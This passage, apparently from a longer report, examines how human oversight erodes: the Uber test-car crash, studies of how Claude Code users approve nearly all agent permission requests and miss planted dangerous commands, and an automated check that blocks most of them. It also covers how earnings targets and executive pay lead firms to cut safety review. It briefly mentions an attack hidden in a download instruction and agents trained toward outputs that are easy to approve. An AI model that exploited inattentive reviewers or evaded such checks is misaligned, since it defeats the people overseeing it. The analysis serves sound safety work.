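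Uber's self-driving software registered that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the car hit a pedestrian. Uber had designed the software to delay hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the human operator in an emergency. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

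Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two operators. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. Uber told investigators that this was an operational decision, which allowed it to increase the number of test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's competitor Cruise used two operators.

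The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because the remaining operator, distracted by her phone, failed to watch the road. It did not name the removal of the second operator as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors three failings at Uber, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and too little protection against "automation complacency", in which people stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

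The NTSB concluded that Uber's decision to remove the second operator gave the remaining operator more to do, took away a safeguard and made the weak supervision more harmful. A second person might have spotted the danger, and would have been a reminder to the first of her responsibilities. But the NTSB did not say that a second operator would have prevented this crash.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might interfere with Uber's. Later tests suggested that the braking system might have prevented the collision or made it less severe. Uber had separate reasons for these changes, but together they made safety depend much more on one person's attention.

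Uber also had warnings that its operators were not always attentive. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Yet supervisors rarely watched video from the cameras inside the cars, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's. By then the fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, which may have reassured Uber more than it should have.

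The case fits Rasmussen's model closely, although Uber said its aim was to run more cars, and the NTSB did not establish that the company was trying to save money. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to two operators and added a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds.

### People who supervise AI agents

Uber paid its operators to watch the car, but most people who use AI agents have to supervise them while doing their own work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default the agent asks permission before each action, but users can let it act without asking. New users did so throughout about 20% of sessions, and experienced users throughout more than 40%. The experienced users had used it for roughly 750 sessions, according to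 The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but an interruption may come too late to stop an irreversible action, and the figures don't show whether users interrupted the actions that mattered. The most experienced users are also unusual. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study in February 2026 must have averaged about five a day. Some may have trusted the agent from the beginning.

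Some evidence suggests that trust grew through use. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of work without a pause grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was steady, without the jumps one would expect if users were reacting only to the release of better models. More ambitious tasks and improvements to the product may also have contributed.

Some of this trust seems to have been deserved. Among Anthropic's staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But success on ordinary work, even difficult work, is weak evidence about the chance of a rare disaster.

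People who still approve every action may not be reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission requests. The company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

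The decline is consistent with fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who clicked through requests fastest would also have reached 50 soonest. The testers might also have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. Even so, 13.6% is a very low catch rate. If the insurer's reviewers caught the same share of disasters, they would prevent about 2 million dollars of expected loss a year, at a cost of 8 million.

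In a position paper that draws on other people's studies, Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it, in addition to tiring them within a session. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, the people watching it get less practice and lose track of what is going on, so they are least prepared to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues also hypothesize a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the training may produce agents whose output is even easier to approve without thinking.

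If they are right, the insurer's careful review could become cursory without anyone deciding to change it, and a cursory review costs more than no review at all.

### Telling drift from learning

Relaxing a check as evidence accumulates is also sensible. A new surgeon operates under supervision and later alone, which people don't consider drift. The insurer's move to a random sample was right on the figures above, and a firm that never relaxed its checks would waste a great deal of money.

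A firm that is learning, rather than drifting, looks for evidence that could stop the change. A few quiet years are poor evidence because they are likely whether or not the change is safe. Before reviewing only a sample, the insurer could keep reviewing every payment for several months and check whether a random quarter of the payments would have revealed each serious fault in time. Before reviewing only the payments that the agent flags, it could count the serious faults in its sample that the agent failed to flag. Either test might show that the insurer should keep its current level of review.

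By this standard, Uber's decision looks like drift. The tablet was a good reason to think one person could handle the notes, but it was no evidence that one person would keep watching the road. The NTSB found that the company lacked proper means of assessing such risks.

Anthropic did better when it decided to replace most permission requests with an automated check. It ran a test that could have counted against the change, using the same dangerous commands that it had shown the testers, and the check blocked 89% of them. But the company had a commercial interest in the result, and comparing the check with inattentive people doesn't show how it would compare with attentive ones. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but he wanted more independent confirmation.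 He had earlier predicted that coding agents would suffer their own Challenger disaster in 2026. He described an attack, hidden in an ordinary-looking instruction to download some files, that he doubted any automated check could stop.

A firm that is learning will also tighten its checks when the evidence gets worse. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on an AI system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. They offer the term as a way to think about the problem and don't measure how common the gap is.

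Such a gap may show up in records of how often reviewers disagree with the agent. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a falling rate of disagreement could mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewers have given up. The insurer can find out which by having a rested colleague review some of the same payments. If the colleague finds few errors, the agent has probably improved. The insurer should also compare each new arrangement with the original one, because a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

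Some organisations resist drift. In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations that had few accidents for such dangerous work, and called them "high-reliability organizations". Their staff treated small errors as warnings. In one well-known story, a sailor on an aircraft carrier reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted the planes in the air to bases ashore, and the crew searched until they found the tool. The next day, the officers commended the sailor at a formal ceremony.

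These organisations show that drift isn't inevitable, but an insurer would find them hard to copy. A carrier crew gets constant practice at landings and quickly sees its mistakes, and a navy doesn't have to match a competitor's prices. These organisations may also be less reliable than their reputation suggests. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found a series of close calls in the control of American nuclear weapons, which had seemed a model of reliability.

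An insurer could still praise an employee who stops a large batch of payments over a suspicion that turns out to be wrong. Planting errors in the AI agent's work would give reviewers some of the practice they lack, because reviewers who expect to find an error every week have a reason to keep looking.

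## Meeting quarterly earnings targets at the cost of long-term value

A listed company can face pressure to cut costs by a specific amount before the quarter ends, because investors compare its earnings per share with the average of analysts' forecasts. In the running example, dropping human review adds 2 million dollars to the insurer's quarterly earnings before tax, or one cent a share if it has 200 million shares. Missing the forecast by one cent can hurt a company's share price. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, eBay's fell 22% when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent below the forecast, although investors may also have been reacting to other news that day.

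Dropping review to gain that cent would be short-termism, which means giving up long-term value to improve the results investors will see soon. Economists disagree about how common it is. Many used to doubt that it could work, since investors who know that managers inflate their earnings should ignore the added amount.

### How managers borrow from future earnings

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers can have a reason to inflate earnings even when investors aren't fooled. In his model, a company's earnings depend partly on its lasting strength and partly on luck, and investors can't tell the two apart. High earnings this year are some evidence of high earnings later, so the share price rises with earnings. Managers can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, for instance by skipping spending that would have more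 than paid for itself. Stein calls this borrowing against future earnings at a bad interest rate, and outsiders can't see it happening.

Suppose the insurer's chief executive owns 1% of the shares and will sell a tenth of that stake this year. Investors want a return of 10% a year, and they treat 30 cents of each extra dollar of earnings as permanent. To fit the model, assume that the added expected loss of $12 million comes a year after the saving of $8 million, and that the company pays out all its earnings as dividends.

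If she drops review, her dividend rises by 80,000 dollars. Investors see an extra 8 million in earnings, treat 2.4 million of it as permanent and value the company at 24 million more, which adds 24,000 dollars to the price of the shares she sells. The shares she keeps will lose her an expected 108,000 dollars next year, or about 98,000 in present value. Her total gain of 104,000 is larger than that loss, so she drops review. If she were not selling any shares, she would gain 80,000 and lose about 109,000, so she would keep review.

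In general, managers in the model go on borrowing until one more dollar of earnings this year costs

(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

dollars next year. Here r is the return that investors want, π is the fraction of her shares that the manager will sell, and α is the weight that investors give to current earnings. Long-term shareholders would want her to stop at 1 + r, or $1.10. With the numbers above she stops at $1.59, and dropping review costs only $1.50 for each dollar it saves. Stein lets π stand for anything that makes a manager care about today's share price, such as the threat of a takeover, a need to raise money by issuing shares, or pay that depends on the price.

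Investors in the model expect managers in her position to drop review, and they allow for it when they read the accounts. If she keeps it, they will find earnings 8 million lower than they expected and conclude that the business itself is weaker. The company's stock market value will then fall by 24 million because she made the right decision. So she drops review, the company is worse off, and the share price already reflects the damage. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Everyone would prefer that managers didn't borrow from future earnings and that investors trusted them not to, but such trust would give each manager a reason to start.

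In Stein's model, managers who raise current earnings by borrowing from future earnings always have to repay them the next year. The insurer's chief executive usually wouldn't have to, because removing human review adds only about an 8% chance of a disaster in any year.

### Why human review is an easy cut

The trap exists only for spending that outsiders can't observe. Investors can see whether a company has built a new factory. Stein's example of hidden investment is giving clients more staff time, which earns their loyalty over the years but appears in the accounts as higher operating costs. Human review of AI is hidden in the same way. An insurer's accounts combine the reviewers' wages with other claims-handling costs, and the disasters the reviewers prevent don't appear at all.

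Investors also expect AI to reduce costs. When an insurer's claims costs fall, they can't easily tell whether its AI agent has improved or people have stopped checking it. If investors attributed the whole saving of 8 million dollars a year to better software and expected it to last, they would value the company at 80 million dollars more, assuming a 10% return. In fact it would be worth 40 million dollars less, because it would be losing an average of 4 million a year. An insurer that kept its careful reviewers might look bad at using AI.

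Companies under pressure seem to cut spending that immediately reduces profit. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, compared American companies that just met analysts' annual profit forecasts with companies that just missed them, using data on about 1,500 firms from 1990 to 2018. Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly at the firms that just met the forecast, and spending on overheads such as sales and administration grew 3.5 points more slowly. The gap for buildings and equipment was 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Accounting rules may explain the difference, because a company must subtract research and overheads from this year's profit but can spread the cost of a machine over many years, so cutting the machine raises this year's profit less.

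Terry warns that these comparisons don't show the effect of meeting a target, since firms that meet it may differ in other ways from firms that miss it. But far more companies land just above their forecasts than just below, which suggests that some make adjustments to meet them.

A case that Stein describes also suggests that the accounts affect what companies are willing to pay for. Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker, invested in start-ups through a subsidiary, and their losses did not reduce its reported profits until accounting standards changed in 1985. These investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986. But the company's spending on its own research also reduced reported profits, and it kept growing, so the accounting change can't have been the only factor.

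### What finance executives say they would do

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked finance executives about sacrificing long-term value to meet quarterly earnings targets. They emailed a survey to 3,174 members of a professional organisation and left paper copies at a conference in New York in November 2003. Executives at 401 companies answered, a response rate of about 10%. They also interviewed 20 executives, most of them chief financial officers.

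Some 80% of executives surveyed agreed that their company might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, if it seemed likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. In the same situation, 55% agreed that it might delay a new project, even if that meant a small sacrifice in value, and only 8% said it might change its accounting assumptions. One interviewee explained that auditors can question a company's accounting choices but can't easily challenge an ordinary business decision. Reducing the number of claims reviewers would be an ordinary business decision.

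Another question described a project with a return of 16% at a company whose capital cost 12%. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still meet the forecast exactly, and at 59% if the project would make the company miss it by ten cents a share.

The survey's most famous result is that 78% of executives would give up some value to avoid a "bumpy" path of earnings: 52% of respondents would make a small sacrifice, 24% a moderate one and 2% a large one. This is weaker evidence that executives would remove human review than it seems. A sudden loss of 150 million dollars would make an insurer's earnings much bumpier, and review makes that loss less likely. Executives who wanted smooth earnings over twenty years should therefore be glad to pay for review. They would drop it only if they were thinking about the next few quarters, so the answers about cutting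 spending to meet a target are more relevant.

In the interviews, executives described a situation much like Stein's trap. They said investors expect any well-run company to be able to find an extra cent or two, and so assume that a company that misses its target has run out of ways to do so. One compared a missed target to a cockroach, because anyone who sees one assumes there are hundreds more behind the walls. Several executives took part in the practice even though they deplored it.

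Executives also had personal reasons to meet earnings targets. In the survey, 77% agreed that meeting targets helps the management team's reputation outside the company, and 40% agreed that it helps employees earn bonuses. One executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." That exaggerated the risk, but Terry found that chief executives and finance chiefs who just met their forecasts were 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave in the following year than those who just missed. The average departure rate was 12.3%.

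These answers record what executives thought their companies might do in hypothetical situations, and nine out of ten of those approached didn't reply. But executives had little reason to exaggerate their willingness to destroy value, so the true figures could be higher.

### Injuries at companies that just meet the forecast

The closest evidence on whether earnings targets affect safety is a 2017 study of workplace injuries by the accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, they matched injury reports from individual American workplaces with the earnings of the companies that owned them. Their data covered 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, with more than 35,000 yearly workplace records.

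The study focused on companies that met the earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, because those are the most likely to have cut something to get there. Injury rates at these companies were 5 to 15% higher than at companies that missed the forecast or beat it by more. The median rate was 4.24 injuries per 100 workers, compared with 3.69 at the other companies.

Lower spending on safety seems to be part of the explanation. Companies don't report that spending separately, so Caskey and Ozel used discretionary spending per employee as a stand-in, and found that injuries rose as this spending fell. Employees also seem to have worked harder. At the companies that just met their forecasts, a 10% rise in output per employee went with about 1% more injuries. An insurer could similarly cut spending by dismissing its reviewers, or keep them and give each one twice as many payments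 to check.

The link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker where injuries cost a company more. Among companies that just met forecasts, injury rates were more than 6% lower at workplaces with strong unions and 4.8% lower in states where insurance against workers' injuries was expensive. They were also lower at companies that relied on government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Caskey and Ozel suggest on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that such costs make managers less likely to overlook safety when a target is close.

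Companies don't land just above the forecast at random, so something else about them could explain part of the difference. But UCLA Anderson Review lists other studies with similar findings, in which companies close to their forecasts released about 15% more toxic chemicals and were nearly 14% more likely to underpay staff illegally. Another study found that safety improved in the two years after private equity firms bought public companies and took them off the stock market. This is consistent with quarterly targets doing harm, though the new owners also wanted a clean safety record for when they sold.

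### From common injuries to rare disasters

It is less certain that the same pressure makes companies neglect a failure expected once in ten years, but there is good reason to think the effect would be larger. At the rates above, a factory with 1,000 workers has about 42 injuries a year, so a manager who cuts safety training will soon see the results. An insurer that drops human review has a 90% chance of getting through the first year without a disaster. If managers let injuries rise when they see the evidence within months, they have even less to deter them when the evidence may take a decade to appear.

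But injured workers bear much of the cost of their injuries, while the insurer would bear the whole 150 million. A board might also discuss a risk of that size, though it would never look at a training budget. Caskey and Ozel also excluded regulated companies and financial companies, whose staff mostly sit at desks, so their results don't cover insurers.

A company's injury record can also be a poor guide to its risk of disaster. BP's refinery in Texas City had a low injury rate before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that the low rate had misled BP about the danger of a major accident, and that cost-cutting by senior executives had made the refinery less safe. Attention to small accidents can sometimes improve a whole operation, though. According to MIT Sloan Management Review (2024), the aluminium company Alcoa set a goal of zero injuries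 at all its 342 facilities, and its managers found that meeting it required them to understand and control the manufacturing process much more closely. Costs fell, quality improved, and earnings per share rose more than 600% in six years. Alcoa is a single success story, and a company could not count disasters caused by AI agents the way Alcoa counted injuries.

Repeating the injury study with disasters in place of injuries would not work either. Even if all 868 companies had been in the data for all ten years, an annual failure rate of 0.02 would have produced only about 174 failures. If 25% of the records came from companies that had just met their forecasts, those companies would have had about 43 failures. A 12% increase would add about five, but chance alone often moves such a count by six or seven. A failure might also come years after the quarter of the cut that led to it.

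The studies of earnings pressure described here concern injuries, research and ordinary spending, so they don't show whether earnings targets lead firms to cut human review of AI. Researchers could test this by looking for the cuts rather than the disasters that might follow. Firms that use AI agents can record what share of the agents' actions a person checks. If that share fell in the last weeks of a quarter at companies close to their forecasts, but not at companies comfortably above them, that would be good evidence that targets were responsible.

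### What targets cost the economy

Terry also estimated what short-termism costs the United States as a whole. In his model, boards penalise managers who miss profit targets because managers enjoy running large research programmes and would otherwise spend too much on them. This discipline makes the average company worth about 1% more. But it also leads managers to cut research that would have helped other companies, which slows economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year. Terry puts the total loss to the public at about the same as a permanent 1% cut in everyone's consumption.

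Those figures don't apply to human review, since much of the loss comes from discoveries that other companies would have used, but the point about discipline still applies. A head of claims who likes having a large department might keep cursory reviewers who cost the insurer 2 million dollars a year more than they save. Pressure to meet an earnings target would remove them, but it would also remove careful reviewers, whose loss would cost the insurer 4 million a year. Shareholders therefore gain from the pressure only when more than two-thirds of the review it removes is cursory.

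### Are stock markets really short-sighted?

Some economists think the problem of corporate short-termism is exaggerated. Kaplan (2018), in *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, argues that critics have been accusing American companies of it for at least 35 years, so the damage should be visible by now. He looked for it in corporate profits, valuations, and the record of venture capital and private equity, and found little. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming More Short Term Oriented* similarly points to record research spending and to share prices that were historically high compared with earnings, which suggests investors were willing to wait for growth.

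Stein (1989) offers a reason why investors who fixate on this quarter's profit will also pay a great deal for young companies that are losing money. A start-up's current earnings are a poor guide to its future, so investors give them little weight and managers gain little by inflating them. He quotes a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." An established insurer is in a different position because this year's earnings are a fairly good guide to next year's.

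Kaplan's evidence is also too broad to rule out mistakes of the kind in the running example. A loss of $4 million a year would be hard to find in a large insurer's profits, let alone the whole economy's. Stein himself thought accounting data would seldom reveal short-termism, because managers are least likely to cut what the accounts show most clearly. That protects his theory from some of the evidence against it but also makes the theory hard to confirm.

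Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, makes a different objection in *Is Stock-Market Short-Termism Really Behind Climate Change?* (Project Syndicate, 2022). He thinks people confuse short-termism with selfishness. A company is short-termist if it gives up a larger profit later for a smaller one now. A company that pollutes a river because it will never have to pay for the damage is selfish, and would pollute even if its managers planned a century ahead. The same is true of an insurer that drops human review because its customers would bear most of the loss. It would have a reason to keep review if it had to pay for that loss, but not if its managers simply became more patient.

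Roe also considers true short-termism a minor problem. Many studies fail to find it, and he notes that only 2% of the executives in the survey by Graham and colleagues would make a large sacrifice for smoother earnings. But most of them said they would make a small one, and dropping review requires no more than that from a big insurer. It adds a small chance of losing 150 million dollars at once, which averages out to 4 million a year.

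Analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies with more analyst coverage, especially where internal governance is weak or few workers belong to unions. Executives at these companies are also more likely to discuss safety when they present their results. Analysts may prefer to follow well-run companies, which could explain the lower injury rates. The finding is still compatible with Caskey and Ozel's, since the analysts who set a company's target can also question how the company met it.

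Investors can ask about injuries because companies keep records of them. To ask useful questions about human review, they would need to know what share of an agent's payments people check and how many planted errors the reviewers catch. If the insurer published those figures, investors could tell a better agent from an unchecked one. The chief executive in Stein's model would then lower the share price by dropping careful review.

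## Executive tenure and bonuses that end before the failure comes

A manager who knows exactly how dangerous it is to drop human review may still profit from dropping it. Suppose the insurer's head of claims knows that a failure costs the firm $150 million and that the failure rate is 0.02 a year with review and 0.10 without it. She will leave in three years. Her contract pays her 2% of any saving she makes, so dropping review earns her $160,000 a year, or $480,000 in all. A failure before she leaves would cost her $1.5 million in lost pay and damaged prospects.

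The chance of a failure within three years is 1 − e^(−0.06), or about 6%, with review and 1 − e^(−0.30), or about 26%, without it. Dropping review adds about 20 percentage points, at an expected personal cost to her of about 300,000 dollars. On average, she comes out about 180,000 dollars ahead, while the firm loses 4 million dollars a year. She also has a 74% chance of collecting the whole bonus and leaving before a failure.

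She drops review mainly because she collects 2% of the saving but bears only 1% of the loss. Her short stay matters less, since she would make the same choice even if she planned to stay for ten years. Each extra year would bring another bonus as well as another year of risk.

Suppose a failure would cost her 3 million dollars, so that she also bears 2% of the loss. How long she has left in the job then matters if failures take time to discover, as in the running example, where the fault goes unnoticed for months.

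| Time left in the job | Bonus for dropping review | Expected personal cost if failures surface at once | Expected personal cost if they surface after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $160,000 | $226,000 | $116,000 |
| Three years | $480,000 | $603,000 | $517,000 |

If failures surface at once, an executive keeps human review whether she has three years left in the job or one. If they take six months to surface, she keeps it with three years left but drops it with one, because her successor will have to deal with anything that goes wrong in her last six months.

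These sums assume that the manager cares only about her average payoff. If she dreads losing 1.5 million dollars, she might keep human review even though removing it would earn her more on average. But a manager can see without doing any arithmetic that the bonus is certain and the failure probably won't happen before she leaves.

### Steady income with a hidden loss

Fund managers can make the same kind of bet with other people's savings. In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005), Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, describes "tail risks", which pay generously most of the time but have a small probability of a severe loss. He thought these were the easiest risks to conceal from investors who receive regular reports. A pension fund that sells guarantees against a company's default, for example, collects premiums every year until the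 company fails. To judge such a manager's true performance, investors would need a record far longer than the period that determines the manager's pay.

Some funds had already shown the pattern. Hedge funds that traded on small price differences between bonds never lost more than 2.58% on average in any month from 1990 to 1997, but they lost more than 6% in both September and October 1998. In 1994, several American money market funds, which investors regarded as riskless, nearly lost some of their investors' original money because managers had used risky derivatives to raise returns. Parent companies had to rescue some of these funds.

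Rajan contrasts these managers with the bankers of the 1950s and 1960s, who earned largely fixed salaries and risked ruin if their depositors panicked. Those bankers were extremely cautious, which kept depositors' money safe. He also thinks the system was very inefficient, because depositors and borrowers had little choice. A head of claims on a fixed salary would be cautious too, since she would gain nothing by dropping even cursory review. A bonus for savings, like an earnings target, gives her a reason to drop review, whether it is cursory or careful.

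A contract that rewards only the real savings is surprisingly hard to write. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) illustrate this with Oz, an imaginary fund manager with no talent for investing. Oz raises 100 million dollars and promises to beat government bonds, which pay 4%. He sells 111 contracts, each requiring the fund to pay 1 million dollars if an event with a 10% chance happens that year, such as a large rise in the stock market. Buyers pay 100,000 dollars per contract, the average payout. Oz then puts all the money, about 111 million dollars, into government bonds.

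Nine times out of ten, the event doesn't happen, and the fund ends the year with about 115.5 million dollars, a return of 15.5%. If it does happen, the fund pays out 111 million, and investors are left with 4.5 million. Oz charges 2% of the fund each year and 20% of any return above that of the bonds. Over five years he can expect to earn more than 19 million dollars, and the fund has a 59% chance of surviving all five. If the insurer goes five years without review, it has almost the same chance, 61%, of avoiding a failure.

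This works for any target. With a fair bet, anyone can turn 1 dollar into 1 + α dollars with probability 1/(1 + α) and lose the dollar otherwise. Repeating the bet for T years produces an unbroken record of beating the market by α a year, with probability

1/(1 + α)^T.

An unskilled manager therefore has a 74% chance of beating the market by 3% a year for ten years running, and a 39% chance of beating it by 10% a year.

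A penalty for failure seems the obvious answer, but Foster and Young show that it doesn't separate the two kinds of manager. Suppose managers must put up a deposit, D, and forfeit it if the fund collapses. A skilled manager can multiply money by a factor G, relative to the market, over the life of the fund. She could have invested the deposit herself and gained D(G − 1), so she will run the fund only if her fee is larger than that. A gambler who imitates her record earns the fee with probability 1/G and loses the deposit with probability 1 − 1/G. He will take the job if

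fee/G > D(1 − 1/G).

Multiplying both sides by G gives fee > D(G − 1), which is the skilled manager's condition. Any deposit large enough to deter a gambler who cares only about averages will therefore also deter the skilled manager the investors want to hire. In the later journal version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), Foster and Young conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones by their past returns alone.

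The insurer has this problem if it judges managers by their costs. In most years, a manager who has removed the human reviewers will look as good as one who has improved the AI agent until it no longer needs review.

But the insurer can look at more than results. Its head office can easily find out whether anyone still checks the payments, whereas a hedge fund's investors may not know what the fund owns. *Risk choices and compensation design* presents a theoretical model in which managers can choose a project that earns slightly more in normal times but has a small chance of disaster. In that model, paying managers in something like shares can be the best arrangement if the firm also has a cheap and effective way to monitor the risks they take. Head office would still have to work out how dangerous it is to stop checking, which is harder than finding out that someone has stopped.

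### What chief executives cut when their shares vest

Companies pay chief executives partly in shares and options that "vest" over several years. Executives can't sell the shares or use the options until they vest. In Stein's model of short-termism, managers sacrifice more long-term value when they are about to sell more of their shares. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen tested this in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), using 26,724 quarterly observations of American companies from 2006 to 2010.

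The test relies on vesting schedules, which companies usually set years ahead, so this quarter's news is unlikely to determine how much vests now. Share sales would be a weaker test, because bad news about the business could explain why a chief executive sells shares and cuts investment in the same quarter.

Edmans and colleagues found that companies' investment grew more slowly in quarters when more of their chief executives' shares and options vested. An increase of one standard deviation in the amount vesting was associated with a fall in the growth of research and capital spending equal to 0.2% of the company's assets a year. That is 11% of the average investment rate, or about $1.8 million a year at a company of median size. Chief executives also sold about $140,000 more in shares in those quarters, 16% of the average amount. Their companies were more likely to announce that earnings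 would be better than expected, and the chief executives' sales were concentrated just after such announcements.

The investment cuts may have been good for the companies: if chief executives tend to invest too much, concern for the share price might make them drop wasteful projects. They would then be expected to improve efficiency elsewhere too, but Edmans and colleagues found no change in operating costs relative to sales. Boards might also have timed the vesting for periods when there would be little worth investing in, but the result held when the researchers counted only shares and options granted at least two years earlier, when a board could hardly have foreseen conditions in a particular quarter. Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, still acknowledges that it is difficult to show that such actions erode long-term value.

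The study is good evidence that when executives can sell their shares affects what their companies spend, but the effect is modest. Chief executives had an average of $785,000 vesting in a quarter and another $5.7 million unvested, so most of them still had a good deal to lose from harming the company. The study covers spending on research, buildings and equipment, not safety checks.

### How long executives stay

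Chief executives' expectations of still being in the job when a failure comes depend partly on how long chief executives usually last. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) reports that, among 1,500 listed American companies, chief executives who left in 2025 had served an average of 8.5 years, down from 9.2 the year before. About 37% left within five years and another 37% by their tenth year. Russell Reynolds Associates' *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes* (2026) gives an average of 7.1 years for 2025.

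The two recruitment firms count different companies. Spencer Stuart includes many small American ones, where only 29% of departing chief executives left within five years, compared with 45% in the S&P 500. Russell Reynolds Associates covers leading stock indices around the world, and average tenure varies a lot between them. Departing chief executives had served an average of 6.4 years at companies in Britain's FTSE 100 and 10.3 years at those on the continental exchange Euronext. British boards can give a chief executive notice at any time, and they answer to scattered shareholders who can be impatient. Many companies on the Continent have a family or a state as a large shareholder, and chief executives in some countries serve fixed terms.

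Tenures then appeared to jump. *Global CEO Turnover Index* (O'Kelley, Sanderson and Combe, 2026) reports that CEOs who left in the first quarter of 2026 had served an average of 10.0 years worldwide, up from 6.6 a year earlier. The FTSE 100 average rose from 1.1 years to 12.5, but this reflects the small number of departures in one quarter more than a change in British boardrooms. For the first half of the year, *Global CEO Turnover Index* (O'Kelley and Combe, 2026) gives an average of 9.0 years.

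These averages include only people who left. In the first half of 2026, 101 chief executives left, the fewest in any first half for nine years. O'Kelley and Combe suggest that rising stock markets may have reduced the pressure on boards to replace chief executives. If boards dismiss fewer struggling newcomers, long-serving chief executives will make up a larger share of those leaving. The average tenure can then rise by years even though the time a new chief executive can expect to serve has changed much less.

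On any of these figures, many chief executives will still be in the job when the failure comes. One who dropped review on her first day and stayed for 8.5 years would have a 57% chance of facing a failure. In financial services, where the American average tenure was 10.3 years, the chance would be 64%. But the decision can come at any point in a chief executive's tenure. Someone who serves 8.5 years has, on average, a little over four years left when she considers a proposal to drop review, and the chance of a failure in that time is about 35%.

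A head of claims could decide, without the chief executive, how many payments people check. Neither recruitment firm tracks how long division heads stay in their posts, but they may well move sooner than chief executives, since a good record in one division can lead to a better job. About 30% of the new chief executives in Spencer Stuart's figures for 2025 had been running a division. A head of claims who is promoted after two years of lower costs leaves the risk to her successor, but she remains at the company, where people may remember that she dismissed the reviewers.

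Keeping human review could also shorten a chief executive's tenure. Spencer Stuart reports that in 2025 boards and investors had less patience with chief executives who were slow to transform their companies for AI. Russell Reynolds Associates reports that the number of chief executives who left after 30 to 36 months rose by 79% that year. A chief executive who expects the board to judge their performance within three years has good reason to want savings before then.

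### Managers and budgets at Texas City

BP's Texas City refinery, the site of the 2005 explosion, is an example of rapid management turnover in a dangerous business. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the refinery had had nine plant managers since 1997, five of them between 2001 and 2003.

A few weeks before the explosion, safety consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees told the refinery's leaders that they had never seen leadership change so often in so short a time. Managers paid close attention to individual injuries, which, like their budgets, immediately counted for or against them. They found it more acceptable to save money on plant maintenance because "the consequences might occur later, on someone else's watch."

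The bonus scheme encouraged this. Cutting costs determined 50% of the bonus and safety 10%. In 2003 and 2004, safety was measured only by the injury rate, which left out deaths. Until 2003, the bonus had also depended on how many of the actions needed to prevent major accidents the refinery had completed. After BP removed that measure, the completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the manager responsible for preventing such accidents linked the fall to the change. This is only one site, and budget pressure could also explain the fall, but the fall is what one would expect if managers neglect rare disasters when their pay doesn't depend on preventing them.

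The people running the refinery knew that it was dangerous. Its business plan for 2005 warned that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months.

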